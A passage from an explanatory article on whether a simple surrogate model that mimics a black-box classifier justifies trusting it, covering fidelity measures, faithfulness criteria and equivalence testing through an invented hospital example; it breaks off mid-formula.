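# Testing whether a simple model that mimics a black box justifies trusting it

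## What does it mean to test a black box through a simple model that mimics it?

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. The workings are hidden when, for example, a company sells predictions through an interface and keeps the model secret. They can be too complicated to follow even when anyone can inspect the model, because a neural network may contain millions of numbers, hardly any of which means anything alone. A surrogate is a simpler model that someone builds to reproduce the black box's outputs. It may be a short rule, a linear formula that adds up weighted inputs, or a small decision tree, which is a branching series of questions with an answer at the end of each branch. A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is also a surrogate when someone uses it to mimic the black box.

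People can read a surrogate, and if its answers nearly match the black box's, they may take what they learn from it to be true of the black box too. *Annexe 3*, from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists surrogates among the supplementary ways to explain an opaque system and describes them as an understandable proxy for it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a language model wrote surrogates for models that predict death or disability after a stroke. In the main experiment, the language model could only send in patient data and read the predictions, as an outside customer could.

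Engineers use the word "surrogate" differently, to mean a fast emulator of a slow computer simulation (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*). This kind of surrogate doesn't have to be understandable to people, and it is often a black box too.

### Fidelity and accuracy

In an invented example, a hospital runs a black box that reads patients' records and flags those who seem to need urgent review. A doctor proposes a surrogate that flags any patient for whom a nurse answers yes to at least two of three bedside questions. The hospital runs both models on the same 1,000 patients. These patients are a held-out sample, meaning that the doctor used none of them to write or choose the rule.

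| | Rule flags | Rule does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box flags | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Black box does not flag | 15 | 945 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two models give the same answer for 970 patients (the 25 whom both flag and the 945 whom neither flags) and different answers for 30. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's, so the rule's fidelity, measured simply as the share of matching answers, is 97%. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match what is true in the world. We can't calculate it from this table, which has no column for the patients who needed urgent review. Fidelity is 97% whether those patients are all among the 25 or mostly among the 945, though in the second case both models would miss most of the patients who needed review.

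Liu and Yang scored each surrogate by comparing its outputs with the audited model's outputs on a later group of trial patients. They used no information about the patients' outcomes, so the scores measured only how closely each surrogate matched the model.

Building a surrogate means trading fidelity against simplicity. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem as

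$$\min_{g \in G} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where $h$ is the black box, $G$ is the set of models simple enough to read, $L(g,h)$ measures how badly a candidate $g$ fails to match $h$, $R(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity the builder will give up for a simpler model. True outcomes appear nowhere in the formula.

The formula doesn't specify which inputs the match should cover. A global surrogate imitates the black box over the whole population, as the doctor's rule is meant to do for every patient. A local surrogate imitates it only near a single input. For example, it might describe how the black box's answer for one patient would change if her temperature or blood pressure were slightly different. A good local surrogate for that patient can be useless for another.

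### Where surrogates came from

Psychologists were fitting simple formulas to the judgements of human experts well before anyone did the same to a neural network. The idea took hold in machine learning in the 1990s under the name "rule extraction". Neural networks often predicted better than rule-based programs, but nobody could read them, so researchers tried to recover readable rules from trained networks. In 1995 Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging the extracted rules, including fidelity, and *Am I Building a White Box Agent* describes their scheme as one of the most influential of the period.

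The best-known method of that time is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented in 1995. TREPAN treats the network purely as something to query. It takes the cases on which the network trained and relabels them with the network's own answers. Then it grows a decision tree, one question at a time. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data as the branches divide, since fewer and fewer cases reach each one. TREPAN gets round this by generating artificial cases that fit the branch and sending them to the network for an answer. To choose where to extend the tree next, it scores each branch point $n$ by

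$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

that is, by the estimated share of cases that arrive there, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree still disagrees with the network. Effort therefore goes where it can remove the most disagreement. Many of the resulting questions have the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which is also the form of the doctor's rule. A cap on the number of questions keeps the tree readable.

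Craven and Shavlik reported accuracy and fidelity as separate percentages of the same test cases. On 303 heart-disease records, their trees gave the same answer as the networks on 94.1% of test cases. Those networks had a single layer of at most 40 hidden units, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely a surrogate can match a modern model.

A second line of work wanted copies for a different reason. Large models are slow and expensive to run, and a small model that behaves like a large one saves money. Bucilă and colleagues called this model compression in 2006, Ba and Caruana wrote of mimicking models in 2014, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) gathers these and related efforts under one description, the transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model into a convenient one. The name that stuck, distillation, comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge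 in a Neural Network*. Their small model learns from the large model's probabilities as well as its final answers. A network that sorts images gives each possible label $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities by

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels, so that unlikely labels have more influence on the small model's training. In the paper's example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A small model that learns such differences learns how the large one generalises.

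Distillation does not by itself make a black box easier to inspect, because the small model is usually another neural network, which takes less compute to run but is about as hard to interpret. It did contribute a way of thinking about a model's knowledge, which Hinton and colleagues suggest is best seen as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors" rather than as the particular numbers stored inside the model. On this view, two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs contain the same knowledge, however differently they are built. Anyone who vouches for a black box because a simple model mimics it relies on a similar idea.

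Local surrogates became popular with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the work of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered versions of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and collects the black box's output for each. It gives more weight to the versions that stay close to the original, and fits a linear formula with few terms to the weighted results. In symbols, the explanation of the prediction for input $x$ is

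$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

This is the earlier trade-off, with $f$ for the black box and $\Omega$ for complexity. The new term, $\pi_x$, makes the surrogate local by weighting points by their closeness to $x$. If a model classes a patient as having flu, the explanation might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since an input that matters across the population may not matter near one case, and vice versa.

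### The argument for trust

The title of the LIME paper is a question about trust, which is different from trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude that one person takes towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of that other person. The distinction applies well enough to models, even if it turns out that nobody can strictly trust a machine. A doctor may trust a model that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. An explanation can strengthen both attitudes without changing the model. Showing that surrogates make people more trusting therefore does not show that a surrogate gives them good reason to believe the black box is trustworthy.

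The argument that tries to supply such a reason has three steps. In the hospital it runs like this:

1. **Inspection:** the doctors have examined the three-question rule and found it acceptable.
2. **Agreement:** a test shows that the black box nearly always gives the same answer as the rule.
3. **Conclusion:** so the black box is acceptable too.

Only the second step is a statistical claim. "Nearly always" refers to the disagreement rate, the probability that the two models give different answers on a case drawn from some stated population. That population is called the evaluation distribution, and here it might be all the patients this hospital admits in a year. The hospital cannot run both models on patients who have not arrived yet, so it runs them on a sample and estimates the disagreement rate from the results.

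Agreement can sometimes be proved without sampling. Vidal and Ferry describe algorithms that turn a large collection of decision trees into one tree that provably gives the same answer on every possible input. Such a proof requires full access to the model's structure, which a customer who sees only predictions does not have. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, take a more modest approach from the philosophy of science. They accept a surrogate when it matches the black box on every observation so far, and revise it as soon as an observation conflicts with it. They do not claim that the black box uses the surrogate's rules, and they offer no guarantee about untried inputs. The hospital needs more than this because it has to worry about next month's patients.

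The first step is to judge whether the rule's three questions make medical sense, whether the rule depends on anything it should not, and whether the ward can accept the kinds of mistakes the rule makes. Data may help with some of these judgements, but comparing the rule with the black box does not help with any of them.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated, non-statistical assumption that whatever makes the rule acceptable carries over to any model that nearly always agrees with it. This is true of some properties, such as a manageable workload. The rule flags 40 of the 1,000 patients and the black box differs from it on 30, so the black box flags at most 70, and a ward with staff to review 70 patients will cope with either model. But suppose the doctors accept the rule because it never misses a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The black box lacks that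 property if it disagrees with the rule on even one patient with sepsis. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the disagreement rate, but it would not justify the assumption.

### What a hypothesis test does

The agreement step relies on a statistical test, which a coin example can illustrate. Someone suspects that a coin is biased, tosses it 20 times and gets 15 heads. The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.04. Many researchers set a threshold of 0.05 in advance, called the significance level, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. As Stark (2016) explains, a small p-value means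 that either the explanation being tested is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened.

People very often mistake the p-value for the probability that the coin is fair. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read such results and found this mistake among students, clinicians and researchers with years of statistical training.

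Taking a large p-value to show that the null hypothesis is true is another mistake, and it does more damage to claims of agreement. Suppose the 20 tosses give 12 heads. The p-value is now about 0.50, far above the threshold, but the test has not shown that the coin is fair. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would average 12 heads in 20 tosses. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis. The same data may be just as ordinary under many other hypotheses.

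Power measures how vulnerable a test is to this problem. It is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a test with 20 tosses will detect the bias only about 13% of the time, while one with 200 will detect it nearly 80% of the time. A test with low power will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis, whether or not that hypothesis is true.

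A confidence interval gives more information than whether a test rejects a single value. It is roughly the range of values that the data do not reject. For 12 heads in 20 tosses, the 95% confidence interval for the coin's chance of heads runs from about 36% to 81%, so that chance is still very uncertain. If the method's assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time over many repetitions. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

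In the hospital, 30 disagreements among 1,000 patients give a 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate of about 2% to a little over 4%, if the 1,000 are a random sample of the patients the hospital cares about. If the hospital tests the null hypothesis that the two models do not differ and fails to reject it, it is in the same position as the person with 12 heads, and a smaller sample would have made that result more likely. To support the agreement step, the hospital has to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the models disagree more often than it can tolerate.

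## How is agreement between the two models measured?

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of matching answers, which is 97% for the doctor's rule. For a surrogate $g$, a black box $h$ and a sample of $n$ cases, it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=h(x_i)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) separates this sample figure from "probabilistic fidelity", which describes the whole population and equals one minus the disagreement rate.

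### The base-rate problem

A rule that never flags anyone would match the black box on 960 of the 1,000 patients, an agreement rate of 96%. Someone could write that rule without knowing anything about the black box, yet the agreement rate of the doctor's three questions is only one percentage point higher. Whenever one answer is much more common than the other, a rule that always gives the common answer will have a high agreement rate.

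Weather forecasters ran into this problem in the 1880s. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began forecasting twice a day whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 regions of the United States. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the results of 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. But Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and the constant forecast would have predicted none. Finley's figures measure accuracy, since they compare forecasts with real weather, but the arithmetic is the same for fidelity.

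### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two human raters, is a common remedy. As *Beyond kappa* explains, it compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that the raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual rates but their answers were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the hospital, each model flags 4% of patients. If their flags were unrelated, the probability that both flag a patient would be 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and the probability that neither does would be 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. So $p_e$ is the sum, 0.9232, and kappa is (0.97 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.61. The rule that never flags anyone gets a kappa of 0.

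Kappa also depends on the base rate. If the two models each flagged 500 of the 1,000 patients and still disagreed on 30, chance agreement would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.94. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes this tendency of kappa to be higher when raters use all the categories about equally often. A reader therefore can't judge whether a kappa of 0.61 is good or bad without knowing how rare the flags are.

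Critics also dispute how the formula defines chance. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, Cohen's model unrealistically treats raters as if they always guess. Two raters may give the same common answer because they both recognise the common case, yet kappa discounts their agreement as chance. Likewise, the rule and the black box may both not flag a healthy patient because they both respond to her normal blood pressure, rather than by coincidence.

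### Fidelity per class

It is often more informative to report fidelity separately for each of the black box's answers. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, use two such rates alongside the overall one:

$$\text{true positive rate} = P(g=1 \mid h=1), \qquad \text{true negative rate} = P(g=0 \mid h=0)$$

"True" here means only that the surrogate matches the black box. The doctor's rule agrees with the black box on 945 of the 960 patients the black box does not flag (98.4%), but on only 25 of the 40 it does flag (62.5%). The 62.5% matters most to anyone who wants to understand the black box's flags, but it is also the less certain figure because it is based on only 40 patients.

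The average of the two rates, sometimes called balanced fidelity, is about 80% for the doctor's rule and 50% for the rule that never flags. Balancing removes the advantage of always giving the common answer, but the result still depends on how hard the cases within each class are. *AtomEx* (2026) reports 99% balanced fidelity for scorecards that imitate an image classifier's decisions about whether a picture belongs to a class such as beagles. Most of the test pictures outside the class showed largely unrelated subjects. The scorecards agreed with the classifier on 99–100% of the pictures it rejected by a wide margin. Agreement fell to 51–80% on pictures it narrowly rejected, though this range comes from only 13 pictures for one class and 5 for another. In a typical run for beagles, 34 of the 41 pictures that a scorecard wrongly accepted came from closely related classes.

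### Comparing scores

Many black boxes calculate a score or a probability and then apply a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same answer, so a comparison of answers ignores the difference. From here on, $f(x)$ is the black box's score for case $x$ and $g(x)$ is the surrogate's. The usual measure for scores is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar f)^2}$$

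where $\bar f$ is the black box's average score. $R^2$ is 1 if the scores match exactly and 0 if the surrogate does no better than giving everyone the average. As *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes, it is negative if the surrogate does worse than a constant. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) uses the same formula to show readers how far they can rely on its linear summary of a black box. In *When stakes are high* (2020), which built surrogates for insurance models, the best type of surrogate had an average $R^2$ of 90% over six datasets and exceeded 90% on four of them.

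$R^2$ depends on both how far the surrogate's scores are from the black box's and how much the black box's scores vary. If the average squared gap is 0.01, $R^2$ is 0.9 when the black box's scores have a variance of 0.1, but 0.5 when they have a variance of 0.02. A surrogate can therefore have a lower $R^2$ on a ward where patients are similar to each other, even if its errors are no larger there.

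Measured agreement also depends on the scale. Some analysts compare log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, instead of probabilities. The gap between 0.001 and 0.01 is about a tenth of the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 when measured in probability, but more than five times as large when measured in log-odds. Log-odds therefore suit a hospital that cares whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, while probabilities suit one that cares mostly about patients whose risk is near 50%.

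Rank correlation compares only the order in which the two models put the cases, not the size of their scores. A surrogate that halved every patient's risk would therefore get a perfect rank correlation. That would be fine for deciding whom to see first but dangerous for telling patients their risk. *Petal-X* (2024) used Spearman's rank correlation to test simple formulas that imitate SCORE2, a model of cardiovascular risk. It treated the level of agreement that counts as adequate as a separate decision from the choice of measure, and set that level by comparison with the existing graphical charts for SCORE2.

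### Squared difference and the Brier score

When both models give probabilities, the simplest measure is the average squared difference between them,

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[(g(X)-f(X))^2\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the evaluation distribution. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, connects this quantity to the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. The Brier score of a forecast $p$ is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose that for a given patient the event really does happen with the black box's probability $f$. Since $Y^2 = Y$ when $Y$ can only be 0 or 1, the expected scores of the two models are

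$$\mathbb{E}[(g-Y)^2] = g^2 - 2gf + f$$

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2] = f^2 - 2f^2 + f = f - f^2$$

Subtracting the black box's expected score from the surrogate's leaves

$$g^2 - 2gf + f^2 = (g-f)^2$$

The squared difference between the two models' probabilities is the surrogate's expected Brier-score regret relative to the black box, which is the extra loss a user of the surrogate should expect if the black box's probabilities are right. For example, if the black box gives a patient a 30% risk and the surrogate gives 50%, their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25. The regret is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between the two risks.

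That condition is strong. If the patient's real risk is 50%, the surrogate's expected score is still 0.25 but the black box's is 0.29, so the surrogate is the better forecaster. The regret measures fidelity, and it measures accuracy only to the extent that the black box is accurate.

### Skill against a reference

An average squared difference of 0.03 means little until we know what a trivial surrogate would achieve. Burger borrows the forecasters' remedy, which is to measure improvement over a stated reference $r$, and calls the result Target-Model Skill:

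$$\text{TMS}_\mu(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

A skill of 1 means an exact match, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means a worse match than the reference. For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the squared difference is 1 for each disagreement and 0 otherwise, so $D$ is the disagreement rate. The doctor's three-question rule disagrees with the black box on 30 patients, and the rule that never flags disagrees on 40. The doctor's skill relative to the rule that never flags is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25, which means the doctor's rule disagrees with the black box a quarter less often.

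$R^2$ is the same formula with the black box's average score as the reference. Kappa uses the same formula too, but its reference flags patients at random, as often as the surrogate does. Random flagging would disagree with the black box on 7.7% of patients, nearly twice as many as never flagging, so it is much easier to beat. This is why the same 30 disagreements give a kappa of 0.61 and a skill of 0.25. The gap is even wider for Finley's forecasts, which have a kappa of 0.36 (meteorologists call it the Heidke skill score) but a skill of −0.86, because Finley made 95 errors and the constant forecast would have made 51.

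The choice of measure can determine which of two surrogates seems better. Suppose a second doctor proposes a wider rule that flags 80 patients, including all 40 that the black box flags.

| Measure | Three-question rule | Wider rule | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Black box's flags matched | 62.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Black box's non-flags matched | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% |
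| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0 |
| $R^2$ on yes-or-no answers | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Skill relative to never flagging | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The three-question rule scores higher on agreement, $R^2$ and skill, while the wider rule scores higher on kappa and on the share of flags matched. On the first three measures, the wider rule is no better than never flagging anyone. It is still the better choice for a ward that wants to know in advance which patients the black box might flag, because it misses none of them. Agreement, $R^2$ and this version of skill treat a missed flag and an extra flag as equally bad, but the ward may consider a missed flag worse.

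### Where the disagreement lies

An overall score can also hide where the two models differ. Divide the population into regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$ that do not overlap and together cover every case. A randomly drawn case falls in region $A_k$ with probability $\mu(A_k)$, and its expected squared difference is then the average within that region. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)}(g,f)$$

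The overall disagreement rate is an average of the regional rates, weighted by each region's share of cases, so a region with few cases has little effect on it. In the hospital, the two models disagree on 37.5% of the patients whom the black box flags and 1.6% of the rest. Because the flagged patients are only 4% of the total, the overall rate is just 3%.

Burger tested how much this matters for local surrogates. The black box was a small neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided, with a predicted probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each place, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate, which is a simple formula that outputs a probability. Each surrogate was fitted on 3,000 random points around its place and tested on another 4,500.

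| Distance from the point to explain | Share of test points | Squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Skill was measured against a constant prediction equal to the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. Near the point the surrogate was meant to explain, the squared difference was twice the overall figure and most of the skill disappeared. The overall score was correct for the points it covered, but nearly four-fifths of them were far from the point of interest. Burger made the task hard by choosing places on the network's decision boundary and by fitting ordinary logistic formulas, without the extra weight that LIME gives to nearby points. The experiment therefore shows that an average can hide poor local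 fidelity, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

### Whether the test cases could exist

Local methods usually test a surrogate on invented inputs, some of which may be impossible. Burger's second experiment used five numerical facts about people in a census dataset, including age, weekly working hours, and gains and losses on investments. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variations by adding random noise. About 73% of the variations broke a physical constraint, mostly because they had a negative gain or loss, which the dataset doesn't allow. Most people have zero for both, and noise pushes each below zero half the time, so at least one becomes negative in three cases out of four.

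Noise that preserved the correlations between the facts broke the constraints about as often as independent noise did (73.2% of cases, against 72.9%). Drawing from the records of similar real people produced no violations. LIME's own generator broke the constraints in only 0.2% of cases on a different set of six facts, of which only age and working hours were numerical, so the 73% rate does not apply to every method. Where impossible inputs are common, a fidelity score largely measures how well two models agree about people who cannot exist.

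### Equal fidelity, different explanations

Burger's third experiment changed only how LIME's surrogates got their training points. The black box was a collection of 100 decision trees, and the test again used 250 people from the census data. Burger scored each surrogate on the 50 most similar people in a held-out sample. When the training points were real records, the average squared difference between the two models' outputs was 0.0064. Shuffling some or all of the facts between records left it between 0.0064 and 0.0066. But the shuffling changed which fact had the largest weight in the surrogate for 16–20% of the people, compared with 8% when the sample was merely redrawn.

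LIME's standard generator changed the top fact for 90% of people and raised the squared difference to 0.0172. It differs from the other procedures in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. About 18% of its surrogates' outputs also fell below 0 or above 1. These aren't probabilities, so the Brier-score interpretation doesn't apply to them.

Two surrogates can therefore match a black box's outputs equally well and still give different reasons for its answer. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls the match between outputs external fidelity, which is what every measure so far in this section assesses. The paper distinguishes this from internal fidelity, which requires the surrogate to reach its decisions in the way the black box does.

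Internal fidelity is harder to measure, and researchers have studied it much less. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations. They found 34 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, and three that compare the reasoning. Researchers can run the same explanation method on both models and count how many of the most important features they share, or compare the smallest changes to an input that would reverse each model's answer. They can also compare the models' internal activity directly if both are neural networks and open to inspection, but not if one is a three-question rule, which has no such activity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) surveys many ways to make this direct comparison.

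### Why criteria of faithfulness conflict

Dembinsky and colleagues counted 18 groups of metrics aimed directly at fidelity, in the broad sense of reflecting the model's true reasoning. They found no universally accepted way to quantify it, and few metrics of any kind came with a threshold for a good score. Reasonable criteria can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small example. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20. An explanation assigns each feature a number for its importance, as the weights in a LIME surrogate do. Three criteria judge the explanation by how the score changes when features are removed:

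- **Infidelity** is the average squared error when the importance numbers serve as predictions of how far the score falls as each feature is removed alone. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the score when only the two most important features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the score when those two features are removed. Higher is better.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
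|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation highest (in bold), and none of them contains a mistake. The criteria disagree because the features work in combination. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the model's score by 12 points, more than removing any other feature, yet the model scores only 1 when it has just features 1 and 2.

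Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. They argue that the word "faithful" does not settle these choices, because a list of important features may mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a comprehensiveness test can also give a correct explanation a lower score, because removing a feature may leave the output unchanged if another feature carries the same information.

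On this view, the right criterion depends on what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the principal reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method splits joint effects equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

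Their analysis covers lists of important features, not whole surrogate models, but the hospital has to make similar choices about which patients to compare, what counts as a match, and whether a missed flag is worse than an extra one. It should make them before it sees the results. Otherwise, supporters of the three-question rule can report the agreement rate, supporters of the wider rule can report kappa, and both can claim to have the more faithful surrogate.

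## Which statistical test can show that the two models agree?

The hospital found that the two models disagreed on 3% of its 1,000 patients, and it wants to draw a conclusion about patients it did not sample. Failing to find a significant difference between the models does not show that they agree, just as getting 12 heads in 20 tosses does not show that a coin is fair. People often make this mistake and report a nonsignificant result as agreement.

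### Finding no difference

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two yes-or-no classifiers on the same cases. It uses only the cases on which they give different answers. If the rule alone flags $b$ patients and the black box alone flags $c$, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a large value is evidence that one model flags more patients than the other. In the hospital $b$ and $c$ are both 15, so the statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1, the highest possible. Yet the models disagree on 30 patients.

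The calculation is correct. McNemar's test detects a difference in how many patients the models flag, regardless of which patients they are. Suppose the rule and the black box each flagged 40 patients, with no patient flagged by both. The test would compare 40 with 40, and the p-value would again be 1.

A small sample can also hide the kind of difference the test is meant to detect. Among 1,000 patients, the second doctor's wider rule flags everyone the black box flags, plus 40 more. McNemar's test compares 40 with 0 and gives a p-value of about two in a trillion. With 100 patients in the same proportions, it compares 4 with 0 and gives a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant. If that result counted as agreement, researchers could make the models appear to agree by collecting less data.

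In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) describe the same habit in machine learning, where researchers often claim that two training methods perform equally well because two or three training runs of each showed no significant difference.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ too much, and requires the data to refute it. For the hospital, the steps are:

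1. Before seeing any results, fix a margin, the largest disagreement rate that counts as negligible. Say it is 5%.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that the models disagree on 5% of patients or more.
3. Run both models on the sample and calculate a 95% upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate.
4. If the limit is below 5%, reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the rate is below 5%. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

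The limit is one-sided because only a high disagreement rate is a problem. If the patients are a random sample and the true disagreement rate is 5% or more, the hospital has at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 5%.

As Knopov and Shvai recount, the method comes from drug regulation. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. The standard procedure dates from a 1987 paper by Schuirmann.

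The hospital can easily reject the null hypothesis. If the models really disagreed on 5% of patients, a sample of 1,000 would contain 30 or fewer disagreements only about one time in a thousand. The hospital could still have rejected the null hypothesis with as many as 38 disagreements.

Small samples now make agreement harder to show. With 200 patients, the hospital could accept at most 4 disagreements, and a rule whose true disagreement rate is 3% would pass only about 28% of the time. With 1,000 patients, it would pass about 94% of the time. Knopov and Shvai found an extreme case in an earlier study of Knopov's, which compared two ways of training an image model. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other, inside the margin of 0.01, but the study had only two training runs per method. In simulations calibrated to those runs, the chance of showing equivalence was about 3%. An 80%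 chance would have required about 12 runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

They count training runs because retraining changes a model, and their question is about training methods. The hospital has one fixed black box, so it counts patients. If the supplier retrains the model, the hospital has to repeat the test.

### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on how much disagreement would matter in practice, so statistics cannot supply it. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares simple and more complex probes, which are small models that read another model's internal activity, and sets the margin at twice a tolerance already used in the paper. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points and also reports results for 3 and 7, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser standard.

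A 5% margin is too generous for the hospital, because even the rule that never flags anyone disagrees with the black box on only 4% of patients. In this sample, that rule has 40 disagreements and fails the test by two patients. With 400 disagreements among 10,000 patients, the upper limit on its disagreement rate would be about 4.3%, and it would pass. The hospital needs a margin well below 4%, so that a rule can't pass without using any information about the patients. The three-question rule fails even at 4%, with a p-value of about 0.06.

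The hospital can also compare the two rules directly with McNemar's test, which is suitable here because the aim is to find a difference. For 25 patients, only the three-question rule matches the black box, and for 15, only the never-flag rule does. The exact version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the data from these 1,000 patients do not show that the three-question rule imitates the black box better than a rule that ignores the patients.

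Fidelity on the patients whom the black box flags needs its own margin and test. The rule misses 15 of the 40 flagged patients, and the 95% upper limit for that share is about 52%, so the rule could be missing half of such patients.

### Two ways to calculate the upper limit

The exact binomial method uses the probabilities of a repeated yes-or-no event. The upper limit is the disagreement rate $p$ at which 30 or fewer disagreements would have a probability of exactly 5%:

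$$\sum_{i=0}^{30}\binom{1000}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{1000-i} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 4.05%. Any higher rate would make such a low count even less likely.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that anyone can work out by hand. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent cases, with failure probability $\delta$, it is

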